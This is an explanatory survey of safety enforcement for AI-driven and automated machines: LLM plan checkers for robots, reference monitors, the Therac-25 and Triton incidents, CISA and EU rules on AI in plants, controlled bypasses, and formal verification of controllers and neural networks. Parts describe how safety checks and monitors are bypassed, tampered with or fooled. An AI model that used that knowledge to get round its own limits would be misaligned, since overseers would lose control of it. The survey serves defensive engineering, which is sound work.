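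RoboGuard did far worse here than in its own tests, probably because the hazards were different. Its rules cover dangers such as violence and restricted areas, but many commands in the new benchmark were dangerous because information was missing. For example, a robot told to bring someone a bottle from the fridge may not know what the bottle contains. Obi and colleagues created both the benchmark and SafeGate's first templates, which may have favoured their own system. SafeGate asked for more information on only 28% of ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone.

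SafeGate writes a contract for each command it authorises, with three kinds of condition. Some must hold throughout the task, some must hold before a particular action, and some stop the robot at once. After such a stop, the planner cannot restart the task. The team tested the contracts on a real robot but reports only qualitative results, so the figures in the table do not measure how well the contracts work.

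*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates written laboratory rules into monitors that check each action of a robot. One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The monitor tracks each container's contents and blocks any transfer that would combine the two. In simulation, the unsafe-event rate was 39.5% when a language model translated the rules without training for the task. Training the model and adding fixed rules for chemical names reduced this to 23.8%, and false interventions fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. The remaining unsafe-event rate would be unacceptable in a real laboratory.

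### Slow checks and fast movements

A language model can check a rule about once per second, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey. A vehicle travelling at 6 metres per second covers 6 metres between checks but needs only 3.6 metres to stop, so it could hit an obstacle that it had room to stop for. SafeGate checks its conditions before and after each action, so it could miss a person who steps in front of the robot while it is crossing a room.

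The survey recommends dividing the work between a slow part and a fast safety filter, such as one of the barrier filters described earlier. The slow part turns "stay away from the laptop" into a minimum distance between the robot's hand and the laptop. The filter can then enforce that distance on every movement.

Vision-language-action models are harder to check because they turn images and instructions directly into movements, without a written plan. A checker can test the next few movements, but *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safe movement can still lead to a state from which the model will not complete its task safely. The paper's method, VICS-G, reconsiders the model's choice when an alarm goes off and picks the candidate that seems most likely to leave a safe way to finish.

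In one simulated run, a robot looking for an apple kept repeating a failed forward move and never reached the apple, with a safety cost of 23. A checker that considered only the next movements ended the run early at a cost of 3, before the robot reached the apple. With VICS-G, the robot reached the apple at a cost of 11. Across six settings, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original. VICS-G is a soft constraint because it can choose only among the model's own candidates and does nothing unless the alarm is triggered.

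### Wrong symbols and missing effects

A shield or plan checker works with symbols such as "person nearby" or "valve open". Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a plan that satisfies its formulas, but the proof does not show that the formulas describe the real situation. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard wrote no restriction and let the robot explore. After the robot's sensors added a person to the map, RoboGuard wrote a formula that stopped the collision. If the sensors had missed the person, the plan would have passed the check.

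*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives a similar example from a warehouse. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but has only 0.8 metres of reliably clear space. An outdated map shows the aisle as free. The instruction to go to a pallet is harmless, so it passes a check of its wording, and the motor controller allows the speed because it uses the same map. The paper proposes a separate check of whether the information about the surroundings is reliable enough for the action.

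The rules can also be incomplete even when the symbols are correct. RoboGuard sometimes failed when its language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In LabGuard's tests, even perfect translations of the rules missed 16 of 70 unsafe scenarios, because LabGuard had no type of monitor for some effects, such as reactions that release heat. To catch these scenarios, someone has to identify each effect in the hazard analysis and build a monitor for it.

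The water tank has the same limitation. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second instead of 2, the shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank can overflow within three seconds. The game that produced the shield counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the proof remains correct even if the tank overflows. An extra monitor could sometimes catch the error in time. If nobody is drawing water, the level rises from 93 to 96 litres in the first second, which is impossible under the model. The monitor could then close the valve early, which would cause some wear but prevent the overflow.

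## Keeping the limit beyond the reach of software, attackers and operators

A shield meant to keep a tank below 100 litres cannot do its job if someone changes the limit to 120. Every enforcer described so far has the same weakness. A bug in neighbouring software, an intruder on the plant's network or an operator in a hurry can change a limit, switch off the check or send commands that bypass it.

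### Three properties of a reference monitor

Computer security met this problem early. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned that a hostile user could modify the operating system so that it skipped its own security checks. The remedy was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach protected data. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces a US government security standard, lists its three properties:

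- Always invoked: no route to the data avoids the check.
- Tamperproof: the programs and people it restricts cannot alter it or switch it off.
- Small enough to verify: engineers can analyse and test all of it.

The US standards agency NIST has since widened the idea in its *general reference monitor concept*, which describes the three properties as necessary and sufficient for any mechanism that enforces a constraint. That would include a crane's capacity limiter, but a limiter with all three properties can still apply a wrong load chart.

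The third property matters most in practice because engineers need it to establish the other two. The Air Force had used "tiger teams" to try to break into its systems, and by 1972 every known team had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would prove little, because nobody would know what the team had overlooked. Someone has to examine the whole mechanism to show that there is no way around a check.

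### Separate sensors, logic, power and actuators

Process plants achieve this by building protection as a second system next to the one that runs the plant. The international standard is IEC 61511. In the earlier example, a control computer keeps a reactor at about 360 °C and protection acts at 368 °C. A separate protection system could work like this:

1. Three thermometers that the control computer does not use measure the temperature.
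2. A small separate controller compares each reading with 368 °C.
3. If two of the three readings are too high, it cuts the power to a safety valve in the heating line.
4. A spring closes the valve.

The control computer's valve and the safety valve are in the same pipe, so heat reaches the reactor only while both are open. No command from the computer can hold the safety valve open. The check always applies unless someone has fitted a bypass pipe around the safety valve. The safety valve also closes if the power fails.

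The logic is easy to verify. Three yes-or-no readings have only eight combinations, and an engineer can test them all in an afternoon. Twenty inputs have about a million, which a computer can still check one by one, although timers and memory add more combinations. A neural network that reads camera images has too many possible inputs to check this way.

Sharing a part between the two systems can undo most of the benefit. Suppose the control system fails dangerously once in ten years, and the protection system fails in one of every 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the systems share a thermometer that causes a third of the control failures. When it reads too low, the computer overheats the reactor and the protection system doesn't detect it, so an accident happens about once in 30 years. IEC 61511 permits such sharing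 only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is still acceptable.

A car or drone has less room for duplicate hardware. The rover described earlier runs its safety functions in a separate part of the same computer. This is cheaper, but the software that keeps the two parts separate becomes part of the enforcer, so engineers have to verify it too.

### What the Therac-25 lost

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993).

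The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment used an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, with a metal target between the beam and the patient to produce the X-rays. A turntable moved the right parts into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient at full strength. In one accident the dose was probably 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single treatment.

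Earlier machines had hardware interlocks, independent circuits that blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. On the Therac-25, AECL left most of this job to software. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays instead of electrons and corrected the entry within eight seconds. The software missed part of the correction and set up the machine for a mixture of the two modes.

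A different bug caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. The program added 1 to this variable on each pass, but the variable was stored in a single byte, so it went from 255 back to 0. As a result, the software skipped the check once every 256 passes. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

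Leveson and Turner report that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed patients in Tyler. Its hardware interlocks limited the consequences, so nobody had noticed the error.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL first blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch and announced that the machine was 100,000 times safer. The calculation behind that figure left out the software, and four more overdoses followed.

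In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demanded a hardware interlock on the Therac-25's turntable. AECL also added a circuit that measures the radiation and stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever caused it. Anderson had thought there was little chance of securing a computer system after it was built, but the Therac-25 was easier to repair because every dose passes through the same beam, where a separate circuit could monitor it.

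Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and to treat all of a system's software as one component. Two checks in the same program therefore count as one check. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on software alone, because AECL, the manufacturer, was slow to investigate and the machine's dose detectors gave low readings during overdoses. Thirty years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

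### Triton

The Therac-25's faults were accidental, but in 2017 intruders attacked the protection system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved through the plant's network to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and from there placed malicious software on the controllers. Security researchers named the software Triton.

The attack was discovered because the intruders made a mistake. The controllers' redundant processors compared their programs, found a discrepancy and shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt. If the malware had worked, the intruders could have disabled protection unnoticed and then tampered with the process. In 2022 the United States charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

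The Triton attack showed that separation against random faults does not necessarily protect against attackers. Three identical processors rarely fail the same way at the same time, but all three will run the same malicious program if someone installs it on each. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but the plant had left it in the position that allowed them.

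An operator can turn such a key back, take it out, and set an alarm to go off whenever someone turns it again. The programming computer should stay disconnected from other networks. For the worst hazards, a plant can also keep a protection device that has no software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve. The valve opens at a set pressure, and an intruder cannot reprogram it remotely.

### Guidance on AI in industrial plants

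Adding AI to a plant gives attackers and software errors new routes to the equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers computer systems that control physical processes, such as those in power stations and dams.

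CISA states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. Its reasons include invented answers, poor explanations and response times that may be too slow for control. It also finds that predictive models are commonly used close to the machinery, for example to detect early signs of wear, while language models are used mostly in business offices.

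The guidance recommends sending data out of the plant to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A maintenance model can then receive vibration readings and recommend a repair, but it cannot reach the pump's controls. The safety valve is kept separate for the same reason. Plants should also be able to switch AI features off, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's results can get before ordinary automation or manual control takes over.

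Where AI controls equipment, CISA wants a human in the loop. That works for a decision that can wait, such as when to replace a generator. In the reactor example, the temperature can rise by 2 °C per second, so it can go from 360 °C to 368 °C in four seconds. A person who has to read a screen, judge the AI's proposal and press a button would often be too late. The reactor therefore needs the fixed trip as well as human approval.

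In its voluntary guidance, CISA expects that experienced operators may move from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns in the data. An anomaly detector could find a failing pump long before any single reading is too high. This suggestion deserves more caution, though, because a detector is harder to verify than a setpoint and can drift as the plant changes. A plant can add a detector and keep the setpoint.

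### European rules on changing a limit

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes several of these ideas compulsory for machines sold in Europe. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly and *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body.

Section 1.1.9 of the safety requirements in Annex III deals with accidental and intentional corruption. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not make the machine dangerous. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data on which safety depends. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software, which is one of several record-keeping duties in the regulation.

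Section 1.2.1 covers the control system, and its main rules on limits are:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. This includes changes during a learning phase.
- A machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
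- People must be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe.
- The control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

A robot may therefore keep learning, as long as what it learns cannot weaken its protection. The robot in the separation-distance example needs 1.48 metres between itself and a person when it moves at 1 metre per second. It may learn a better grip or a shorter path. But if it learned to move at 2 metres per second, it would need 2.87 metres, and a scanner set to 1.48 metres would stop it too late. So the manufacturer has to put the speed limit where the learning process cannot change it.

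The rules give little guidance on how to do this. The phrase "could lead to hazardous situations" leaves the manufacturer to judge which settings are critical, and a setting can look harmless until someone combines it with another. For instance, the separation formula depends on reaction time as well as speed, so a software update that slows the robot's response by a tenth of a second also changes its protection.

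The regulation does not cover cars, aircraft, trains or seagoing ships, which have their own rules. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

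Trade unionists object to the delay. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot replace protections guaranteed by law. They are right about the AI-specific duties, but the gap is narrower for the limits themselves because, as EUROGIP notes, the existing safety requirements apply in full from the start, including the ban on hazardous changes to settings.

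### Should a pilot be able to exceed the limit?

Software and intruders should not be able to change a limit, but engineers disagree about whether trained operators should be able to exceed one. Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, have chosen differently. On an Airbus in normal law, the default flight-control mode, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the most lift the limits allow but cannot exceed them. On a Boeing 777, the control column becomes harder to move near the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

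The argument for Airbus's approach is that a frightened pilot can demand the aircraft's full performance without having to judge how close it is to a stall. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York and came down on the Hudson River. The software's stall protection kept it from stalling as the captain pulled back, and all 155 people on board survived. But US investigators also found that the same protection held the nose lower than the captain commanded just before touchdown.

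Pilots can also break an aircraft if its controls allow it. In November 2001, the co-pilot of American Airlines flight 587 reacted to wake turbulence from another aircraft by pushing the rudder pedals hard from side to side. The tail fin broke off and 265 people died. The Airbus A300-600 was an older type without the protections described here. Investigators blamed the pedal movements and listed the sensitive rudder controls and the airline's training as contributing factors.

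Boeing's approach rests on the view that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot must have final authority. Its supporters often cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the aircraft's design limit. Parts of the tail tore off, but the aircraft landed and everyone survived.

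According to the pull-up formula in the section on fighter aircraft, an airliner diving at 30° and 250 metres per second needs about 545 metres of height to pull out at the usual limit of 2.5 g, and about 333 metres at 3.5 g. A pilot who starts to pull out between those two heights can save the aircraft only by exceeding the limit. Airliners have to survive 1.5 times their limit load for a few seconds, so 3.5 g would probably bend the structure without breaking it. However, Airbus's limits on bank and pitch might have kept flight 006 from entering such a dive.

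A stronger argument for override is that the limit can be wrong. When two frozen sensors made the A321 near Bilbao push its nose down in 2014, the crew regained control by switching off part of the air-data system, which put the aircraft into alternate law. Even Airbus's hard limits can therefore be overridden, though the crew took some time to find out how. The ability to override isn't enough on its own, since the 737 MAX crews could counter MCAS and still lost control.

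Accident statistics are unlikely to settle the matter, because modern airliners of both makes crash very rarely and differ in many other ways. The answer can depend on the limit. Accelerometers measure load factor directly and seldom fail together, so a hard load limit will rarely be wrong. Angle-of-attack sensors stick out into the airflow, where ice can block several at once, so a limit that depends on them has a greater need for a quick override that pilots have practised well.

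### Dose limits that nurses can override

Hospitals offer more direct evidence, because smart infusion pumps have both soft limits, which a nurse can override, and hard ones.

In 2010 Trbovich and colleagues asked 24 nurses to treat patients in a simulated ward and planted errors in the orders. When the wrong dose exceeded a hard limit, 75% of the nurses corrected it on a smart pump, compared with 38% on a traditional pump. When it exceeded only a soft limit, the smart pump made no significant difference. The study was small and the nurses knew it was a simulation, but the contrast between hard and soft limits is informative because the nurses used the same pumps under both.

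A 2005 trial on real wards, however, found no measurable reduction in serious medication errors when infusion pumps gave dose warnings. Rothschild and colleagues followed 744 admissions for heart surgery, switching the warnings on and off in alternating periods. They counted 87 serious errors with the warnings off and 93 with them on. During the periods with warnings, nurses bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of infusions. A pump running outside its library has no dose range to compare with, so neither a soft nor a hard limit can act. Such bypasses violate the reference monitor's requirement that the check always be invoked.

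People also override warnings because most of them are needless. Suppose nurses start 1,000 infusions, five of them with a dose ten times too high. The soft limit catches all five but also stops 95 correct infusions for patients with unusual needs. A perfectly careful nurse would override 95 of the 100 warnings, while one who had stopped reading them would override all 100 and let every error through. Because the two override rates are so close, a hospital has to look at which warnings nurses override as well as how many. CISA similarly asks plant operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real problems.

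A hard limit can be set higher than the soft limit. If no patient ever needs more than four times the usual dose, a hard limit at five times would stop all five errors in the example and none of the correct infusions. The soft limit can then warn about doses between the two limits. This works for large errors, such as a misplaced decimal point. It doesn't help when a normal dose goes to the wrong patient, and a hard limit set too low could delay a drug that someone urgently needs.

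### Controlled bypasses

Some work cannot be done with every protection active. A technician testing a temperature sensor has to keep the test from shutting down the reactor, and someone teaching a robot a new movement may have to stand beside it. If the machine has no permitted way to do such work, people tend to bypass the protection themselves by taping down a switch or running a wire across a contact. The European Union requires protective devices to be hard to bypass and to allow essential work with as little need to disable them as possible.

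When a machine must run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, the Machinery Regulation sets four conditions that must hold at the same time:

1. The mode selector disables all other operating modes.
2. Dangerous movements continue only while the operator keeps holding a control.
3. The machine moves only under reduced-risk conditions, with no danger from linked sequences.
4. Nothing that touches or triggers the machine's sensors can start a dangerous movement.

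If a machine cannot meet all four, the selector has to activate other measures that make the area safe.

The usual way to lower the risk is to reduce speed. Industrial robots are commonly limited to 0.25 metres per second when someone works inside the fence. With the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, a robot travels about 5 centimetres before stopping from that speed, compared with 1.1 metres from 2 metres per second.

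In a process plant, the person who requests a bypass should not be the one who approves it. The approval lists the device, the reason and the substitute protection, which might be a second operator watching the temperature, ready to press the shutdown button. If the device is one of three voting sensors, the designer must also decide whether either of the remaining two can trip the plant alone or both must agree.

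A bypass needs a time limit because the risk grows with every hour it stays in place. Suppose a plant needs its protection once in ten years on average. If a technician bypasses all of it for eight hours, the chance of an emergency in that time is about one in 11,000. If the technician forgets to restore it for a month, the chance is about one in 120. That is about eight times the chance of an unprotected emergency in a whole year with working protection that fails in one of every 100 emergencies.

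The protection system can end a bypass automatically when the approved time runs out. It should warn the operators first, because ending the bypass while a sensor is still disconnected could trip the plant. It should also automatically record who started the bypass, when it began and when it ended, and keep an alarm on the operators' screen until protection is restored. If any of these steps depends on someone remembering it, the bypass can easily stay in place after the job is finished.

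## Verifying the envelope and its enforcer

A manufacturer who says that an enforcer will keep a machine within its limits is making four claims at once. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and a mistake in any of them can undo the other three. For the vehicle in the running example, the claims are:

| Claim | What it means for the vehicle | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are right | The brakes really can slow it by 5 m/s² | Hazard analysis and measurement |
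| The safe set is invariant | From any state with d ≥ v²/10, it can stop in time | Mathematical proof |
| The code implements the set | The program makes this comparison correctly every time | Proof, code analysis and tests |
| The hardware acts in time | The brakes respond within the assumed delay, even after a fault | Failure rates, injected faults and timing measurements |

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"). Checking the first claim is mostly validation, and checking the other three is verification.

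A proof cannot show that the brakes are strong enough, because it assumes their strength, so engineers have to measure it. If the vehicle slows by at least 5 metres per second squared in all of 59 test stops, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops under the same conditions will do so, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To show directly that only one train stop in a billion falls short, as in the railway example, a company would need about three billion successful stops, so engineers instead measure how much the parts of a brake vary and calculate the combined effect.

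### Proving that the safe set is invariant

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, in which a program makes decisions in steps while the machine moves continuously. Safety claims are written as A → [α]P, which means that if condition A holds at the start, then P holds after every possible run of the program α.

The vehicle's program repeats two steps:

- Control: if d − 0.1v ≥ v²/10, the primary controller may choose any braking rate b from 0 to 5. Otherwise the enforcer sets b to 5.
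- Motion: for up to 0.1 seconds, or until the vehicle stops, the distance d shrinks at the rate v and the speed v shrinks at the rate b.

The proof obligation is

(v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/10) → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0

The star stands for any number of repetitions. Nobody can check infinitely many repetitions one by one, so the proof uses a condition that every repetition preserves. Here that condition is d ≥ v²/10, with v never negative, and the proof has three parts:

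1. The condition holds at the start, by assumption.
2. The condition implies the limit, because v²/10 is never negative.
3. One repetition preserves the condition. If the check succeeds, the vehicle covers at most 0.1v, so at least v²/10 remains, and its speed has not risen. If the check fails, the vehicle brakes fully. After t seconds the distance is d − vt + 2.5t², and the braking distance from the new speed is (v − 5t)²/10 = v²/10 − vt + 2.5t². Both have changed by the same amount, so the vehicle still has enough room.

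The proof covers every primary controller that never accelerates, including a neural network. It also works with variables in place of 5 and 0.1, so it covers any braking strength and any interval between checks.

A person can check this proof by hand, but proofs about real systems can run to thousands of steps. In KeYmaera X, every step must pass a check by a core of about 1,700 lines of code, so an error elsewhere in the software cannot produce a false proof. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on nonlinear dynamics lists KeYmaera X among six tools applied to seven benchmark problems, two of which had hybrid features.

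### From the proof to the running program

A proof applies to a model, which may not match the real machine. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of a proof about a bouncing ball, which would not make any car safer if the file were renamed "car" and the proof repeated.

ModelPlex, a method that works with KeYmaera X, turns the model into a monitor for the real machine. The monitor checks whether the model allows the step between two successive measured states. If it does, the safety proof also covers the new state. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states the central result that the system is safe if the monitor's formula is true for the current measurements and control choices. A Simplex monitor typically checks only whether the primary controller's command is safe, while a ModelPlex monitor can also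 check whether the machine responds as the model predicts.

Suppose the vehicle brakes fully from 6 metres per second, and the model assumes a deceleration of exactly 5 metres per second squared. The model predicts a speed of 5.5 metres per second after 0.1 seconds. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 3, the measured speed is 5.7, so the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. On a very good road the speed might be 5.3, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. The designer can avoid this by changing the model's assumption to a deceleration of at least 5. The proof still holds, because stronger braking shortens the stopping distance.

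The monitor can detect the wet road only after the vehicle has started to brake. If braking starts 3.8 metres from the obstacle, about 3.2 metres remain when the monitor detects the problem, but the vehicle needs 5.4 metres to stop, so it will crash despite the warning. Such a monitor therefore cannot replace a margin for weak brakes. A brief brake test at the start of a journey would help more.

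The program can also differ from the proof. Suppose it stores the speed in whole metres per second, rounded down. At 5.9 metres per second, the program calculates a braking distance of 2.5 metres instead of 3.5. The formula is right, but the vehicle brakes a metre too late. The one-byte variable in the Therac-25 was a similar fault.

Engineers can reduce such errors by generating the monitor's code from the proof instead of writing it by hand. They can also prove that a specific controller stays within a more general one. *Slow Down, Move Over* does this for the rules on safe following distances. The general controller permits a range of accelerations and the specific controller picks one of them, so the proof for the general controller also covers the specific one. Rounding still needs separate attention because the proof uses exact numbers.

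### Verifying a neural network

If a network is part of the enforcer, or if no enforcer can be built, engineers may try to prove properties of the network itself. The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. One required property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

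Each neuron calculates a number z and outputs max(0, z), so it is either on or off. With 300 neurons there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to check separately. Verification tools calculate bounds instead. Take a tiny network with the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

and suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a simple bound gives y ≤ 2, which is not enough. The tool then splits the range at 0.5. In each half, one term is at most 0.5 and the other at most 1, so y ≤ 1.5 and the proof is complete. The best tools use tighter bounds than this and work on many pieces at once on graphics processors.

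The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools answered all 186 questions about the networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

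The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of the other networks:

| Task | Parameters | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Image recognition, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Image recognition, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Image recognition, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
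| Image recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

It answered 2,575 of the 2,699 questions (95%) in the competition's main track, but 1,080 of these concerned two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The solve rates also depend on how the organisers chose the questions. Some VGG-16 questions allowed only one pixel to change, while the α,β-CROWN team had removed easy questions from the transformer set.

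The image questions typically concern whether the network still recognises a particular picture after a small change, such as 1/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. Proving this does not show that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a new picture. ACAS Xu is easier to specify, because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed.

#### Can the verifier be wrong?

Each of the 50 questions in one set had a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof had to be false. Kaulen and colleagues' results show that NeuralSAT, the second-placed tool, reported 12 proofs on this set and CORA reported 18. On the CIFAR-100 networks, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 questions, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so their results conflict on at least 19 questions. NNV has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains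 the conflict.

Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one processor but not on another, because the processors rounded numbers differently. A property proved for exact arithmetic can therefore fail on the computer that runs the system. They suggest that competitions should eventually require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. Errors in a large verifier would then matter less, as errors outside the small core of KeYmaera X already do.

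*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, in which 13 tools faced 3,618 questions about 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding agent, came second. The organisers also tightened the rules so that a counterexample now overrules another tool's proof only if it breaks the property exactly in a fixed software environment. The main track grew from 16 sets of questions to 24, and now includes VGG-16 and the vision transformers.

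#### Verifying a learned safe set

The "safety certificates" in the table are small networks that play the role of the function h, which is positive in safe states. The tool has to prove that the certificate never classifies a forbidden state as safe and that the controller cannot leave the set it describes. On tasks with two to six state variables, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 certificates and refuted the other six. Verification can therefore restore the guarantee that learned value functions lack, at least for small systems, but the result also suggests that unverified certificates may often be wrong.

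Verification of this kind needs a model of the machine. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Zikelic and Henzinger, 2025) presents a method for machines whose dynamics are unknown. A monitor detects behaviour that violates the property, and the developers use these cases to retrain both the controller and the certificate. This made the controllers safer in two tasks. The method cannot prove that no violations remain, because the monitor detects only those that occur while it is running.

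### Verifying the network and the machine together

A network can give commands that are each acceptable and still steer a machine into danger over several steps. Closed-loop reachability analysis therefore checks the network and the machine together. It starts with a range of possible states, calculates every command the network could give, and works out every state the machine could then reach. It repeats this for each control step.

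Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 such problems:

- Cruise control: two cars travel at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres apart, when the front one slows down. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car. All four tools proved that it keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, and they needed between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to do so. One of them assumed that the network reacts continuously instead of ten times a second.
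- Vertical collision avoidance: nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below another one for ten seconds. If it starts by descending at 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved that it does. At 22.5, the result depends on how the pilot follows the advice. At 25.5 and 28.5, the tools found violations.
- Spacecraft docking: a network with two layers of 256 neurons must keep the approach speed below a limit that depends on the distance. Simulations look safe, but no tool has proved it.

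The docking problem shows the method's main difficulty. The calculated range of states has to contain every state the craft could reach, so it is usually a little too large. The excess carries over and grows with each step, until the range includes unsafe states that the craft would never enter. One tool succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities.

Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems barely changed from 2025. The choice of training method can make verification faster. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller that had ordinary training, but only 2.3 seconds for one whose training had allowed for uncertainty about the state. A developer who plans to verify a small controller should therefore consider verification when choosing the training method. These tools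 are still far too limited for a network that drives a car from camera images, so a verified enforcer is the more realistic option there.

The results also cover only a few seconds from a stated range of starting states, whereas the proof for the braking vehicle covers all future time.

### How often the hardware fails

A correct program cannot stop a vehicle whose brake valve has stuck. Industry expresses the required reliability of a safety function as a safety integrity level (SIL), which the general standard IEC 61508 defines as follows:

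| Level | Average probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.000001–0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.001–0.01 | 0.0000001–0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.00000001–0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00001–0.0001 | 0.000000001–0.00000001 |

The first column of figures applies to protection needed no more than once a year on average, such as a reactor trip. The second applies to functions needed more often or continuously.

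The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected. For example, a safety valve may jam open without triggering any alarm, and nobody notices until the next test. Suppose such failures occur at a rate λ of one per million hours, and technicians test the system once a year, which is every T = 8,760 hours. A failure happens on average halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for T/2. The average probability that the system has failed when an emergency comes is

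λT/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

This is within the level 2 band. With a test only every three years, the figure would be about 0.013, which is level 1.

The test also has to find the failures. If it finds only 90% of them, and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the equipment after ten years, the probability rises to about 0.0083. A test that sends a signal to the valve without checking whether it closes could easily miss that many failures.

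#### Common-cause failure

In the earlier risk example, the enforcer was allowed to fail in at most one of every 5,000 critical events, a failure probability of 0.0002. Critical events happened slightly less than once a year, so the first column of figures applies and the requirement is level 3. A single system with a failure probability of 0.0044 would fail about 22 times as often as allowed.

The designer could install two systems, each able to stop the machine on its own. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed is about (λT)²/3, or 0.000026, which easily meets the requirement. But some failures affect both systems. The two valves may come from the same faulty batch, or a technician may make the same mistake on each. If 5% of failures affect both, they add 0.05 × 0.0044 = 0.00022. The total is then about 0.00024, which narrowly misses the requirement.

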